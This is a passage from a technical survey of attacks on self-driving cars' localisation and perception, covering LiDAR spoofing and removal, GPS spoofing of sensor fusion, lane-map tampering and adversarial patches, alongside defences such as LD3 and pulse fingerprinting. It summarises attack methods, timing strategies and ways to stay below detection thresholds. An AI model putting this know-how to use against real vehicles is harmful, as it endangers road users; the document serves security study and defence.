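The choice of site made a large difference in simulation. Across 200 random laser positions, the average error was 1.1 m for removal and 0.7 m for injection. At the position selected by Nagata and colleagues' full method, the errors were 14.1 m and 11.0 m. The random results had a spread of 3 m around their 1.1 m average, so a few positions probably caused most of the error. Putting the laser at the ten places with the highest frame scores gave an error of only about 0.4 m, probably because the score measures where the car is vulnerable, but the laser must also cover the right part of the car's view from where it stands.

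For the outdoor test, they drove a ground vehicle with a 32-beam LiDAR past the laser.

| Position error outdoors | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 8.4 m | 6.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Injection | 4.8 m | 4.1 m | 2.8 m |

Injection had caused larger errors than removal in most of the simulated cases, but removal did more harm to all three programs outdoors. The simulated false wall filled the scan from top to bottom, whereas outdoors the false points appeared in only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers. Nagata and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in synchronising the laser with the sensor. Removal does not depend on synchronisation, so it did not have this problem.

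The only program that used a stored map, hdl_localization, had the smallest errors, but even an error of 2.8 m is enough to put a car in the next lane. This is stronger evidence against map-based localisation than the mirror and cloth experiments, which tested only odometry and SLAM on the road.

The conditions favoured the attacker. Nagata and colleagues limited the LiDAR's range to 50 m to make vulnerability vary along the route, which also removed distant surfaces that might have helped localisation. They assumed a fixed route, like a driverless bus's, and software that used no inertial or satellite data. They measured the distance from the estimated path to the nearest point on the normal path, so errors along the road hardly counted. The figures describe the estimated path, not the path of a vehicle steering by it.

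### Moving false structures away from the map

The slowly moving walls and poles that Tanaka and colleagues used against NDT covered only 20 to 31° of the car's view, well within the angle one laser can cover.

With inertial and speed data, the largest errors were 7 to 12 m across the scenes. Without those data, the error on the street with low buildings reached 23.9 m, more than three times as large as with them. The motion data helped less in the other scenes, reducing the error by about 2 m in the city centre, 1 m on the road with the cottage and almost nothing on the road with two poles. Although the motion data correctly showed that the car was standing still, the filter followed the matches.

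Autoware limited the errors by checking how well each scan fitted the map. As the estimated position moved away from the true one, the real surfaces fitted less well, until the software rejected the match. Before that point, the error roughly equalled the distance the false structure had moved, so the attacker could choose the size of the error by choosing where to stop the structure.

Tanaka and colleagues then let Autoware drive the simulated car with the false estimate. During a right turn, a 4.9 m error made the car turn too early and enter the opposite lane. During a left turn, a 6.4 m error took it onto the pavement, where obstacle detection stopped it before it hit guardrails and plants but could not correct its position. In both cases the estimate also placed the car beyond the stop line, so it failed to stop at the traffic light.

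These simulations used no real laser. The false points came from simulated objects that moved at 10 cm per second, or about a centimetre per scan. When Sato and colleagues measured spoofing, the whole false pattern jumped by about 35 cm between scans. Those jumps might average out over time, but nobody has shown that a real laser can move a false wall smoothly enough for this attack.

### False walls where real structure is plentiful

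*SLAMSpoof* worked best in open places. Its successor, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), targets streets and rooms with plenty of structure, where real points normally outweigh false ones. It changes both the shape and the movement of the false wall.

The earlier wall was part of a cylinder around the LiDAR, so its false points pushed the position estimate in many directions and partly cancelled each other out. The false points of a flat wall or a corner push in only one or two directions. In simulation, these shapes remained effective with about half the angular range that the cylinder needed, so roughly 40°, or 11% of a full circle, could be enough.

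The wall also moved towards and away from the LiDAR. Scan matching attributes part of this motion to the car, as it does with ghost points from a swinging mirror. The attack did the most harm when the distance the points moved between scans was just under the outlier gate's limit, and it weakened when they moved further. Halving the gate also halved the most damaging speed.

In simulation, Nagata and colleagues placed a laser at 100 positions along each of three routes from a campus dataset. They targeted KISS-ICP, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, and counted an attack as successful if it caused an error of at least 3 m. On average, attacks using the old wall succeeded in 22.8% of cases and those using the new one in 87.2%. *SLAMSpoof* had suggested combining LiDAR with inertial data as a possible defence, but FAST-LIO2 and GLIM already do this, so the combination alone does not provide reliable protection.

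The physical test took place indoors with a VLP-16, the sensor on which Sato and colleagues had precisely controlled false points. The new attack succeeded almost every time against all three programs. However, the success rate comes from running the software 100 times on each recorded dataset with different random settings, so it measures how consistently the software failed on those recordings rather than the results of 100 separate attacks. None of the programs used a stored map, and the indoor result does not show how the attack would work on a car in city traffic.

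### Checking the LiDAR against the car's motion

*D-SLAMSpoof* also describes a defence, ISD-SLAM, that uses the motion sensors as an independent check. The software calculates the car's movement from the LiDAR and separately from inertial sensors or wheel rotation, and then combines the differences in direction and speed:

D = w₁E_direction + w₂E_speed.

The weights w₁ and w₂ come from simulated attacks. If D exceeds a threshold, the software discards the LiDAR estimate and continues with the motion sensors alone. When the attack ends, the software restarts SLAM and connects the new path to the old one.

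This differs from ordinary sensor fusion, in which a false LiDAR estimate can keep pulling the combined result away from the truth. In simulation, the check detected 97% of the errors caused by spoofing and prevented the sudden large errors that occurred without it. Of its alarms, 96% were correct. Nagata and colleagues trained it on one course and tested it on others, but they acknowledge that good weights are hard to choose when the route is unknown.

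The car can rely on its motion sensors only for a limited time. Fukunaga and Sugawara cite an error of about 2 m in 30 seconds for even a highly accurate inertial unit. If the error grows with the square of time, as it does when the measured acceleration is off by a constant amount, it passes 0.29 m after about 11 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 160 m in that time. Wheel measurements would extend the time limit, as would satellite positions unless the attacker falsified those too.

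A slow attack would also be harder to detect. In Tanaka and colleagues' simulation, the false structures moved the estimate at about 10 cm per second, a speed difference that ordinary sensor error could hide. ISD-SLAM's tests used the fast-moving wall from *D-SLAMSpoof*, so they do not show whether the check would detect a gradual shift.

### What newer LiDARs prevent

Timing randomisation varies the interval between a LiDAR's pulses, so an attacker cannot predict when the next one will fire. Manufacturers introduced it to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, but it also prevents attackers from placing false points precisely. From the firing intervals of five sensors, Sato and colleagues estimated that false points would scatter by 1.5 m on the least random sensor and 110 m on the most random. Their own formula for converting time into distance gives about half these values, but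 even 75 cm of scatter on the least random sensor would break up a flat wall. The attacks with gradually moving walls therefore need older sensors or a way round the randomisation.

Timing randomisation does not prevent removal attacks, which work without predicting the sensor's timing. Removal still displaced 80% of the Livox Horizon's points and 91% of those from an Intel sensor, although both randomise their timing. An Ouster sensor lost only 28 points, because it uses a different wavelength from the attack laser. This gap in protection is serious because removal was the more damaging attack in the outdoor test of *SLAMSpoof*.

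With pulse fingerprinting, the LiDAR sends two pulses for each measurement, varies the interval between them, and accepts only echoes with the right interval. On the Hesai XT32, which appears to work this way, a removal attack affected only 113 points, about 2% of those in the attacked area. Some false pulses still pass by chance. A more complex fingerprint would need more pulses, but eye-safety rules limit how much light a LiDAR can emit.

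*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who partly knows the LiDAR's scanning pattern can defeat fingerprinting. The adaptive attack removed over 96% of the points in an area 20° wide and 16° high. Laconte and colleagues calculated that even the weakest urban positions tolerated 24°, a wider area than this, when only position counted and the gate was 30 cm. Fingerprinting may therefore still help localisation by limiting how much of the scan an attacker can corrupt, even where it fails to protect an object in that area.

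The same team attacked a car driving at 60 km/h, starting from about 110 m away. Ordinary removal succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away. The car takes about 5.4 seconds to drive those 90 m, or 54 scans at ten scans a second, so a laser can affect a moving car for long enough to matter to localisation. But the team tested only object detection and did not measure errors in the car's position estimate.

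Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, added a second feature to the fingerprint, the ratio of the two pulses' strengths. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the journey. With expected interval Δt and ratio r, the receiver accepts a pair only if

|measured interval − Δt| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − r| ≤ ε,

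where τ and ε are small tolerances. False pulses that match the interval by chance are unlikely to match the ratio as well.

In an indoor test with a pedestrian as the target, this method preserved 73% of the points under attack, all of which were lost without it. If the same proportion held across an 80° sector, the attack would remove about 6% of a full scan instead of 22%. Nonaka and colleagues have not yet run the complete method in real time. They scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the strength check to the recordings afterwards.

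Rejecting false echoes inside the sensor is important because little can be recovered later. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), a removal attack leaves points that are close to random noise, without the structure needed to rebuild the scene. The paper therefore uses the full waveform, a record of the light received over time, which may still contain traces of the real echoes. Most commercial LiDARs do not give the car's software access to this record.

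In a relay attack, the attacker sends the LiDAR's own pulses back to it. Even perfect fingerprinting cannot detect this, because the pulses have the right interval and strength ratio. Relayed points can appear only in the attacker's direction and no closer than the attacker, which rules out many false shapes. A mirror also returns the sensor's own pulses, and Nagata and colleagues used this to evade fingerprinting in *MirrorDrift*.

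## Can false satellite signals or a false map mislead the car instead?

An attacker can mislead the car without changing the street or the LiDAR scan, by falsifying satellite signals or the map. False satellite signals can shift the position estimate directly. In tests on recorded drives, at least 97% of attempts caused errors large enough to take a car off the road, after about half a minute on average. A false map can leave the position estimate correct and still send the car into the wrong lane, because the planner follows the lanes on the map.

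Civilian GPS signals carry no authentication, so a receiver can lock on to a stronger false signal and calculate whatever position the attacker chooses. Engineers generally expected sensor fusion to solve this problem in self-driving cars, because LiDAR and motion sensor readings would contradict the false position.

### How a Kalman filter weights its sources

*Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the fusion design that Baidu built for Apollo. LiDAR matching works best where the surroundings have plenty of shape or texture, while corrected satellite positioning works best in open spaces, where LiDAR has little to match. The filter gives more weight to whichever source is less uncertain at that moment.

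Each source supplies an estimate of its own uncertainty. The LiDAR software bases this on the scatter of candidate positions, as the lorry system does. The satellite software checks how well the signals from individual satellites fit its calculated position. False signals that agree with one another would fit that position well, so the filter could treat a false position as a precise one.

The table applies the earlier formula for a measurement's weight, K = P / (P + V), to a false satellite position as far from the prediction as the outlier gate allows. Five correct LiDAR matches come after the false position, the same number that Apollo receives between two satellite positions. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the uncertainty that the car's motion adds between updates.

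| | LiDAR confident | LiDAR unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the prediction | 3 cm | 30 cm |
| Uncertainty of each LiDAR match | 5 cm | 50 cm |
| Uncertainty of the satellite position | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Weight of the satellite position | 8% | 90% |
| Largest false offset that passes the gate | 20 cm | 62 cm |
| Resulting error | 1.7 cm | 56 cm |
| Error after five correct LiDAR matches | 0.6 cm | 47 cm |

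The satellite receiver is equally precise in both columns. Its weight rises from 8% to 90% only because the prediction has become less certain, and the LiDAR matches are too uncertain to correct much of the error. The attacker can repeat the step a second later, starting from the shifted estimate. With the figures in the second column, the gate begins to reject correct LiDAR matches once the estimate is about a metre off.

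### FusionRipper: waiting for a weak moment

Shen and colleagues discovered this weakness in Apollo while working on *Drift with Devil*. They first looked for the largest error that false satellite positions could cause in ten seconds, trying offsets of up to 10 m at every step on a four-minute recording from Sunnyvale, California. The best attack fell short of the 0.895 m needed to leave a local road in 76% of the ten-second windows, but the error it caused exceeded 2 m in 14%.

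In an artificial recording without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 cm. In an earlier poster by the team, *Security Analysis of Multi-Sensor Fusion based Localization in Autonomous Vehicles*, Shen, Won and colleagues reported an error of almost 2 m from ten false positions on noise-free data, so the result evidently depends a good deal on the test set-up.

Whenever the error exceeded 2 m, it had grown exponentially. The false positions eventually moved the estimate so far that the gate rejected the correct LiDAR matches, and the estimate then followed the satellite data. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It was more common when the fused estimate and the LiDAR match were both uncertain (correlations of 0.42 and 0.44), but had almost no correlation with the inertial readings (0.01).

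An attacker outside the car cannot see these uncertainties, so the FusionRipper attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker follows the car and applies a small, constant sideways offset to its satellite position. If the car visibly drifts within its lane, the filter is probably giving the satellite data a high weight. The attacker then starts the second stage, in which the offset grows exponentially.

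The team tested FusionRipper on six recordings, one from Apollo and five from a Korean dataset, starting an attack at every satellite reading. Attacks that could last two minutes moved the position estimate off the road in at least 97% of cases on every recording, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91%. A comparison on the Apollo recording shows that both stages of the attack were necessary.

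| Attack on the Apollo recording | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Constant offset only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing offset only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random offsets | 3.7% | 0.2% |

The attacks can reach these success rates even though most ten-second windows don't allow a large error, because the attacker can wait for one that does. Two minutes contain twelve separate windows. If each had an independent 14% chance of allowing a large error, there would be an 84% chance that at least one did, and overlapping windows give the attacker more chances.

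The highest rates also assume the best attack settings for each recording, which Shen and colleagues found by trying them all. With settings chosen in advance from other recordings, the rates fell to 84% and 81%. The team let Apollo steer a simulated car during the attack in two scenarios, and the car hit a road barrier in one and a stop sign in the other. They never transmitted false signals to a real car, partly because the law restricts it. They also could not test other companies' fusion software, which is not public. According to the team's account in Synced (2021), a technology news site, 17 of the 29 companies they had warned were investigating and one was working on a fix.

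### How the car's motion changes the outcome

Low LiDAR confidence cannot be the only cause of take-over. The Korean dataset had no suitable map for Apollo's LiDAR matching, so Shen and colleagues used the true positions instead, with a constant, typical uncertainty. FusionRipper still succeeded on all five recordings.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ghost Navigator*, identified the car's own motion as another factor. The filter predicts the next position from the measured acceleration, using the car's heading to work out the direction of that acceleration. If the heading is wrong by 1° while the car accelerates at 2 m/s², the filter calculates a false sideways acceleration of 3.5 cm/s². Uncorrected, this would shift the prediction by 44 cm in five seconds. Uncertainty about the heading therefore makes the predicted position less certain during acceleration, so the filter gives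 more weight to outside measurements.

In noise-free simulations, the filter gave the satellite position more weight as acceleration rose. According to the project page of *The Ghost Navigator*, the weight was lower when the car stood still or braked. The same false positions caused errors up to 31% larger than expected in faster, sharper turns, while turning at a constant low speed made almost no difference. When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues removed satellite measurements of velocity from the filter, the error no longer depended on acceleration.

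The effect in Apollo itself was modest. At speeds from 0.5 to 4.5 m/s, the error after a ten-second attack increased with speed but stayed between about 4.6 and 5.2 m. The practical advantage is that an attacker can time the attack by watching the car pull away from a standstill, whereas sensor uncertainty is not visible from outside the car. The attack therefore does not need FusionRipper's first stage.

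Zhang, Cheng and colleagues compared the two attacks on an Apollo recording, adding large errors in position and timing to imitate real conditions.

| | FusionRipper | Attack timed to the car's motion |
|---|---|---|
| Off the road | 59.5% | 82.0% |
| Average time, with spread | 20.2 ± 12.3 s | 16.6 ± 3.6 s |
| Into the oncoming lane | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Average time, with spread | 24.5 ± 13.2 s | 21.8 ± 2.9 s |

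The new attack's times are much more consistent than FusionRipper's. Its higher success rate is less certain, because Shen and colleagues measured success rates of 84% and 74% for FusionRipper when they tripled the normal position errors, about as high as the new attack's. The 2025 tests also included delays in the attacker's reactions, which may explain part of the difference.

The new attack succeeded every time against Shenlan, an open-source fusion program. This is little evidence of how the car's motion affects the attack, because Shenlan does not use satellite velocity, and acceleration made no difference in the simulations without that input. The attack may have succeeded every time because Shenlan is easy to attack.

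Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also tested a real vehicle running Apollo on a closed road. When they shifted its satellite positions, it struck the kerb both while driving straight and while turning. They altered the data inside the vehicle instead of transmitting false signals, and its top speed was 4.5 m/s (16 km/h). The experiment confirms that a false position estimate can send a real vehicle off course, but it did not test the radio transmission or a car at normal speed.

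### Checking the estimate against the lane lines

LD3, the camera-based safeguard that Shen, Luo and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures the car's distance from the centre of its lane and compares it with the distance that the fused position implies on the map. It adds up disagreements over time:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + |D_fusion − D_camera| − b).

The two D values are the distances from the lane centre, and b is an allowance for ordinary disagreement. LD3 raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. Shen, Luo and colleagues set b at 0.6 m and the threshold at 0.1 m. A disagreement of more than 0.7 m therefore triggers the alarm at once. A steady disagreement of 0.65 m triggers it at the third reading, and one that stays below 0.6 m never triggers it.

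LD3 detected all 562 FusionRipper attacks on recordings from local roads and motorways, with no false alarms. The team had chosen LD3's settings using those same recordings, which makes the perfect scores weaker evidence. A separate 25 km night-time drive is a better test, and LD3 again made no mistakes on 98 attacked stretches and 98 normal ones. A rival method, which checks the position against a model of how the car should respond to its controls, did little better than guessing. On one winding route, its motion model was wrong by more than a metre within a second.

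After an alarm, LD3 brakes and keeps the car in its lane until it stops. It steers by combining the estimates from the camera and the localisation, because the attacker might have fooled either one, and gives less weight to whichever has recently shown the larger deviation from the lane centre. In the tests on recordings, every car stopped within its lane, although four briefly crossed a line on the motorway. When the car braked but still steered by the false position, more than 75% of the attacks on one motorway recording reached their goal even though LD3 had detected them.

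The team also tested LD3 on a full-sized vehicle in a car park, at up to 4 m/s. The vehicle stopped within 10 cm of the lane centre, whereas without LD3 it drifted more than 2 m and somebody had to stop it by remote control. The test covered only the steering response, because Autoware's lane detector could not give distances in metres and the researchers had to supply the true lane position.

One of LD3's two assumptions about the attacker is that nobody attacks the lane detection and the position estimate at the same time. Shen, Luo and colleagues argue that a combined attack would be hard to coordinate, because the attacker would have to place a false road marking in advance without knowing where the position error would develop. When they attacked lane detection alone, the car stayed within its lane.

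The other assumption is that attackers cannot choose where the error appears. LD3 switches off where there are no lane markings, such as at junctions. The team considered this acceptable because only 15 of 1,813 FusionRipper attacks reached their goal there. Attacks timed to the car's motion undermine that argument, since cars often pull away and turn at junctions. Nobody appears to have tested LD3 against *The Ghost Navigator*.

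A well-informed attacker could also keep the disagreement just below the alarm level. The researchers calculated that this would allow an error of 0.7 m, or up to 1.29 m if the attack coincided with a rare lapse in lane detection. Even the smaller error is enough to cross the line on a narrow street. If the alarm does go off, the attacker has still made a driverless car stop in a traffic lane, possibly on a motorway.

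### Does fusion protect the car or add a way in?

Sensor fusion can protect the car from false satellite signals or let them mislead it, depending on the state of the other sensors. When Shen and colleagues removed the LiDAR from their noise-free test, false satellite positions made the position error grow exponentially. With accurate LiDAR matches included, the error stayed below 8 cm. This protection is strong, but it depends on the LiDAR matches keeping enough weight in the filter. *SoK* likewise treats satellite spoofing as a threat to localisation when satellite data dominate the fusion.

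A car that ignores satellites while driving is immune to this attack. The driverless lorries of Cheng and colleagues come close to this, because they use satellite data only to start the system. But they also lose a useful correction. In the cloth experiment with Autoware, satellite positioning brought the estimate back to the correct path.

Adding motion sensors does not fully protect the car. They failed to stop several of the laser attacks on LiDAR, and an attacker can design false satellite positions that match their readings. In *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, Jung and Yoon (2025) used a second inertial sensor to measure the vehicle's motion, then injected false positions that the vehicle's own check did not detect. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) concludes from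 FusionRipper and *The Ghost Navigator* that checking whether sensor readings agree numerically may not be enough.

Part of the problem is that when measurements disagree after a take-over, the outlier gate discards the correct one. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues propose raising an alarm whenever the LiDAR and satellite positions differ too much. The alarm would indicate that something is wrong, but the car would need a third source, such as lane detection, to decide which position to use.

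### Changing the map

Besides the map it matches scans to, a self-driving car may plan its path with a lane map, which stores lane boundaries, traffic rules and connections between roads. Miyu Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) altered the lane map in *Evaluation of Threats and Impacts of HD Map Tampering Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, so their attack misled the planner but did not change the car's position estimate.

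The researchers used Autoware in a simulation of Nishi-Shinjuku, a district of Tokyo. At a junction, they widened a single lane that was 57 m long and about 3 m wide, then measured the greatest distance between the normal path and the new one.

| Lane width on the map | Shift of the planned path | Shift of the driven path |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 0.52 m | 0.60 m |
| 4.0 m | 0.76 m | 0.84 m |
| 4.5 m | 1.03 m | 1.10 m |
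| 5.0 m | 1.27 m | Car stopped early |

Each extra half metre of width moved the planned path by about 25 cm, as expected if the car follows the middle of a lane widened on one side. The simulated car was 1.9 m wide, which left about 55 cm on either side in the real lane, so even the smallest change was roughly enough to reach the line. At 5 m, the sudden change in width produced a path the car could not complete. When the researchers extended the lane into the oncoming one and added a false centre line, the car followed that line closely.

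The attacker must know the map format and the roads that the target cars are likely to use, but does not need access to the cars' own computers. The attacker also needs a way to change the map before the cars receive it, which is harder to get. Miyu Sato and colleagues suggest a compromised supplier or distribution server, false data sent to a service that merges reports from many cars, or edits to a map that anyone can change. They did not attempt any of these. A successful change would affect every car that uses the map, whereas a mirror or laser affects only the cars that pass it. The false data could also remain for weeks or months in map layers that change slowly.

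The study lists tampering with the point cloud map as a further threat but does not simulate it. Shifting every mapped surface by the same distance would affect scan matching in the same way as shifting the whole scan. All the points would support the same false pose, so the resilience calculation would offer no protection. The car would need another source of position, such as satellite positioning, to detect the error.

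Digital signatures can show that a map comes from an approved source and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the original data were correct. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes roadside attacks on the maps that cars build as they drive, and warns that uploading a flawed map to a shared one could mislead every vehicle that relies on the shared map.

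Comparing the map with the lanes a camera detects could expose such errors, whatever their cause. In principle, LD3 would react to a false lane map, because moving the mapped centre line by 84 cm creates a difference between map and camera that exceeds its 0.7 m limit. But the altered lane in the Tokyo simulation crossed a junction, and LD3 does not operate where lane markings are missing.

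## Why can small changes fool camera-based perception?

A sticker or screen that covers part of an object can make a neural network miss the object or get its position wrong. These attacks often work on single images, but they less often change how a car drives, because the car's software combines detections over time before acting on them.

### Many small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input altered, often only slightly, to make a learned model give a wrong output. Attackers usually find one using the model's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each pixel value. They adjust the image using these gradients, much as training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights.

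Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tried two such methods on small robot cars. The first, FGSM (fast gradient sign method), changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Here x is the image and L is the loss, which measures the model's error. The second method, PGD (projected gradient descent), takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, while keeping every pixel value within ε of its original value.

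The robot cars' network took images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. If changing any one of these by one brightness step moves the output by 0.001, then changing them all by one step up or down at random typically moves it by about 0.4, because most of the effects cancel out. If each change instead follows the gradient, so that they all push the output in the same direction, it moves by about 150. Real networks are not linear, so the effect levels off, but the calculation shows why a coordinated change too faint to see can reverse a decision when random noise of the same strength does not.

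Nguyen and colleagues altered the images inside the car's software, so they assumed an attacker who had already broken into it. An attacker without that access has to alter a physical object, which the camera then sees from changing distances and angles. Faint changes rarely work under those conditions, so most physical attacks use a patch, a limited area in which the colours can change a great deal.

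A small patch can fool a detector because the detection of each object depends largely on one region of the image. Many detectors divide the image into a grid and predict objects near each cell, each with a confidence score. The software reports an object only if its score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a patch that lowers a stop sign's score from 0.60 to 0.45 removes the sign from the output, and the unaltered buildings and cars elsewhere in the image do little to restore it. In scan matching, by contrast, the many correct points around the car reduce the effect of a few false ones.

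### Stickers on signs and patches on roads

The best-known early targets were stop signs. An attack called RP2 added patches to a sign and hid it from a detector in about 63.5% of cases at distances up to 30 feet (9 m). Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, repeated the test and obtained 61.0%. The patches covered less than the full area of a stop sign, which is about half a square metre for a standard American one.

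*Dirty Road Can Attack*, the source of the lane limits used earlier, used a road patch disguised as dirt. According to Nguyen and colleagues, such patches made automated lane centring steer out of the lane before a driver would have had time to react. A road patch is larger than a sticker, but it covers the part of the view that lane centring relies on most. It also makes the car move sideways without causing any error in its position on a map.

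### High misdetection rates and no missed stops

Wang and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had counted the images in which a detector missed a sign, but had not tested whether a car would then drive past it. They printed full-size signs carrying the most effective published attacks, placed them at the roadside and filmed them along the direction of driving, from 45 m to 4 m away. In simulation, they then randomly removed the stop sign from a car's detections at the rates they had measured. The rest of the driving software, including a tracker, Apollo's planner and the controls, worked normally. The car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

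| Detector | Attack | Sign missed, average over all distances | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | RP2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | SIB | 53.1% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | FTE | 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 41.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0% |

The highest figure overstates how well the stickers worked. YOLO v2 could not detect even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 m, and its miss rate with no attack, averaged in the same way, was 66.4%. The stickers reduced detection only within 10 m, which is roughly the distance a car needs to stop from 25 mph under hard braking. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

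The tracker accounts for most of the remaining gap. It starts to follow an object after H detections in a row and drops it only after R misses in a row. In Apollo, H is 4 and R is 6. If an attack hides the sign in 60% of frames at random, the chance that the detector misses it in any given six consecutive frames is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. With R set to 40, as in one research system, the corresponding chance for 40 frames is about one in a billion. On a real road, neighbouring frames look alike and misses tend to come in runs, so a real tracker could lose the sign more easily than this simulated one.

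The result also depended on how hard the car could brake. A car that brakes gently has to recognise the sign from further away, where detectors are less reliable. When Wang and colleagues lowered the deceleration from 6 to 3.4 m/s², the original attack on YOLO v5 made the car run the sign at 35 mph in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's.

They then redesigned the attacks for the distances at which a missed sign still affects braking. For the three attacks they improved, the miss rate in that range rose from 27–34% to 57–85%. The share of trials in which the car passed the stop line rose by about 70 percentage points on average, although it varied from 10 to 100% with the detector and the speed. The overall miss rate is a poor guide to what a car will do. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 had a lower overall miss rate (62.3%) than the original attack on YOLO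 v2, yet it made the car run the stop sign in every trial at 35 mph.

Some older attacks did affect driving without being redesigned. A T-shirt with an adversarial pattern meant to hide a pedestrian led to collisions in 60 to 100% of simulated runs at 35 mph, depending on the detector, and in 0 to 20% at 25 mph.

### Commercial sign recognition

Commercial cars have been harder to attack than research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on the sign recognition of four car models, and 28 of the 30 combinations failed. An attack could work every time against one function of one system, but that success did not carry over to others.

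The study attributes much of this to what it calls spatial memorization. Once the system has recognised a sign, it remembers it until the car has passed the sign's location, even if the camera no longer sees it. This protects the car against attacks that hide signs but makes it more vulnerable to fake ones. Suppose the camera takes 60 usable images during the approach, one recognition is enough, and the result in each image is independent of the others. An attack with a 95% chance of hiding the sign in each image has only a 4.6% chance of hiding it in all 60. A fake sign with just a 5% chance of being recognised in each image has a 95.4% chance of entering the memory.

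### Turning the tracker's memory into a weakness

An attack that only hides an object from a tracker may have to succeed in 98% of 60 consecutive frames, according to Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *ControlLoc*. Their attack needs only three or four frames, because it alters the tracker's prediction and the tracker then carries the error forward.

The tracker predicts where each object will be in the next frame and pairs it with a detection that overlaps the prediction closely enough. ControlLoc first makes the detector report a car slightly to one side of its true position, but close enough to pass the overlap test, so the tracker estimates that the car is moving sideways. The attack then hides the car for a few frames, during which the tracker extends the false movement. When the detector correctly detects the car again, its true position no longer overlaps the prediction. The tracker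 keeps the false track for R frames and gives the real car a new track only after H detections. If R is 60 and the camera takes 30 frames a second, the false track lasts two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 28 m.

This resembles the attacks on satellite positioning, in which a false measurement just inside the outlier gate shifts the next prediction. But an object track may receive only one measurement per frame, which leaves no others in that frame to check a false one against.

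The victim brakes for a parked car that seems to be pulling out or drives into a stationary car that seems to have moved aside, depending on the direction of the shift. On recorded drives, with patches that covered 12% of the target car on average, the attack broke the link between the car and its track in 98.1% of cases. For the physical tests, the team inserted the patches into an ordinary advertisement and showed it on a 32-inch monitor at the back of a real car. The attack worked in 79% of 360 video clips taken in sunshine, under cloud and at night. An earlier attack of the same type, which the team rebuilt for comparison, never worked outdoors.

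Ma and colleagues measured how far the tracks moved in the videos and fed those movements into Apollo in a simulator, so no real car crashed or braked. In their results section, they report a collision or an unnecessary stop in 77.5% of runs, but their abstract gives 72.5% for collisions and 96.3% for stops, an average of 84.4%. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the detector, but only needs to know how the tracker pairs detections with tracks. With LiDAR added, the attack still succeeded in 76.8% of runs when Apollo's sensor fusion treated the camera as the main sensor, but LiDAR could often correct the error when it was the main sensor.

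### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

A stereo camera measures distance by comparing the images from two lenses. It finds the same spot in both and measures the disparity d, the number of pixels by which the spot has shifted. The distance is then

Z = fB / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the lenses. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 12 cm, an object 10 m away has a disparity of 12 pixels.

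A pattern that repeats every s pixels looks almost the same after a shift of s, so the software finds several good matches instead of one. The object appears to be 15 m away if the software picks a match whose shift is 4 pixels too small, and 7.5 m away if the shift is 4 pixels too large. A row of identical lamp posts causes the same ambiguity, which can arise without a neural network.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control how far away real obstacles appeared. With one popular commercial camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m further away or 12 m closer. In a real driving setting, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h. They traced the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample and calibrate their pixels,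 and found a similar weakness in learned depth models.

Repeating a pattern is not always enough to fool a depth model. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a plainly repeated patch 7 m away was estimated to be 7.1 m away. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), patches designed pixel by pixel for one of nine depth models worked poorly on the others.

Small changes can fool stereo matching even though it is a geometric method, like scan matching. Stereo software calculates the depth at each spot mainly from the pixels around it, whereas scan matching estimates the car's pose from the whole scan.

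### Camouflage against several cameras

Newer camera systems merge the images from all around the car into one overhead map of features, known as a bird's-eye view (BEV). A patch on one side of another car may be hidden from some cameras or appear at a steep angle in others. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore covered the whole car with a printed pattern. In their simulations, systems detected a car with an older small patch about as well as one with normal paint. This comparison favours the new pattern because the team did not adapt the older designs to its test conditions.

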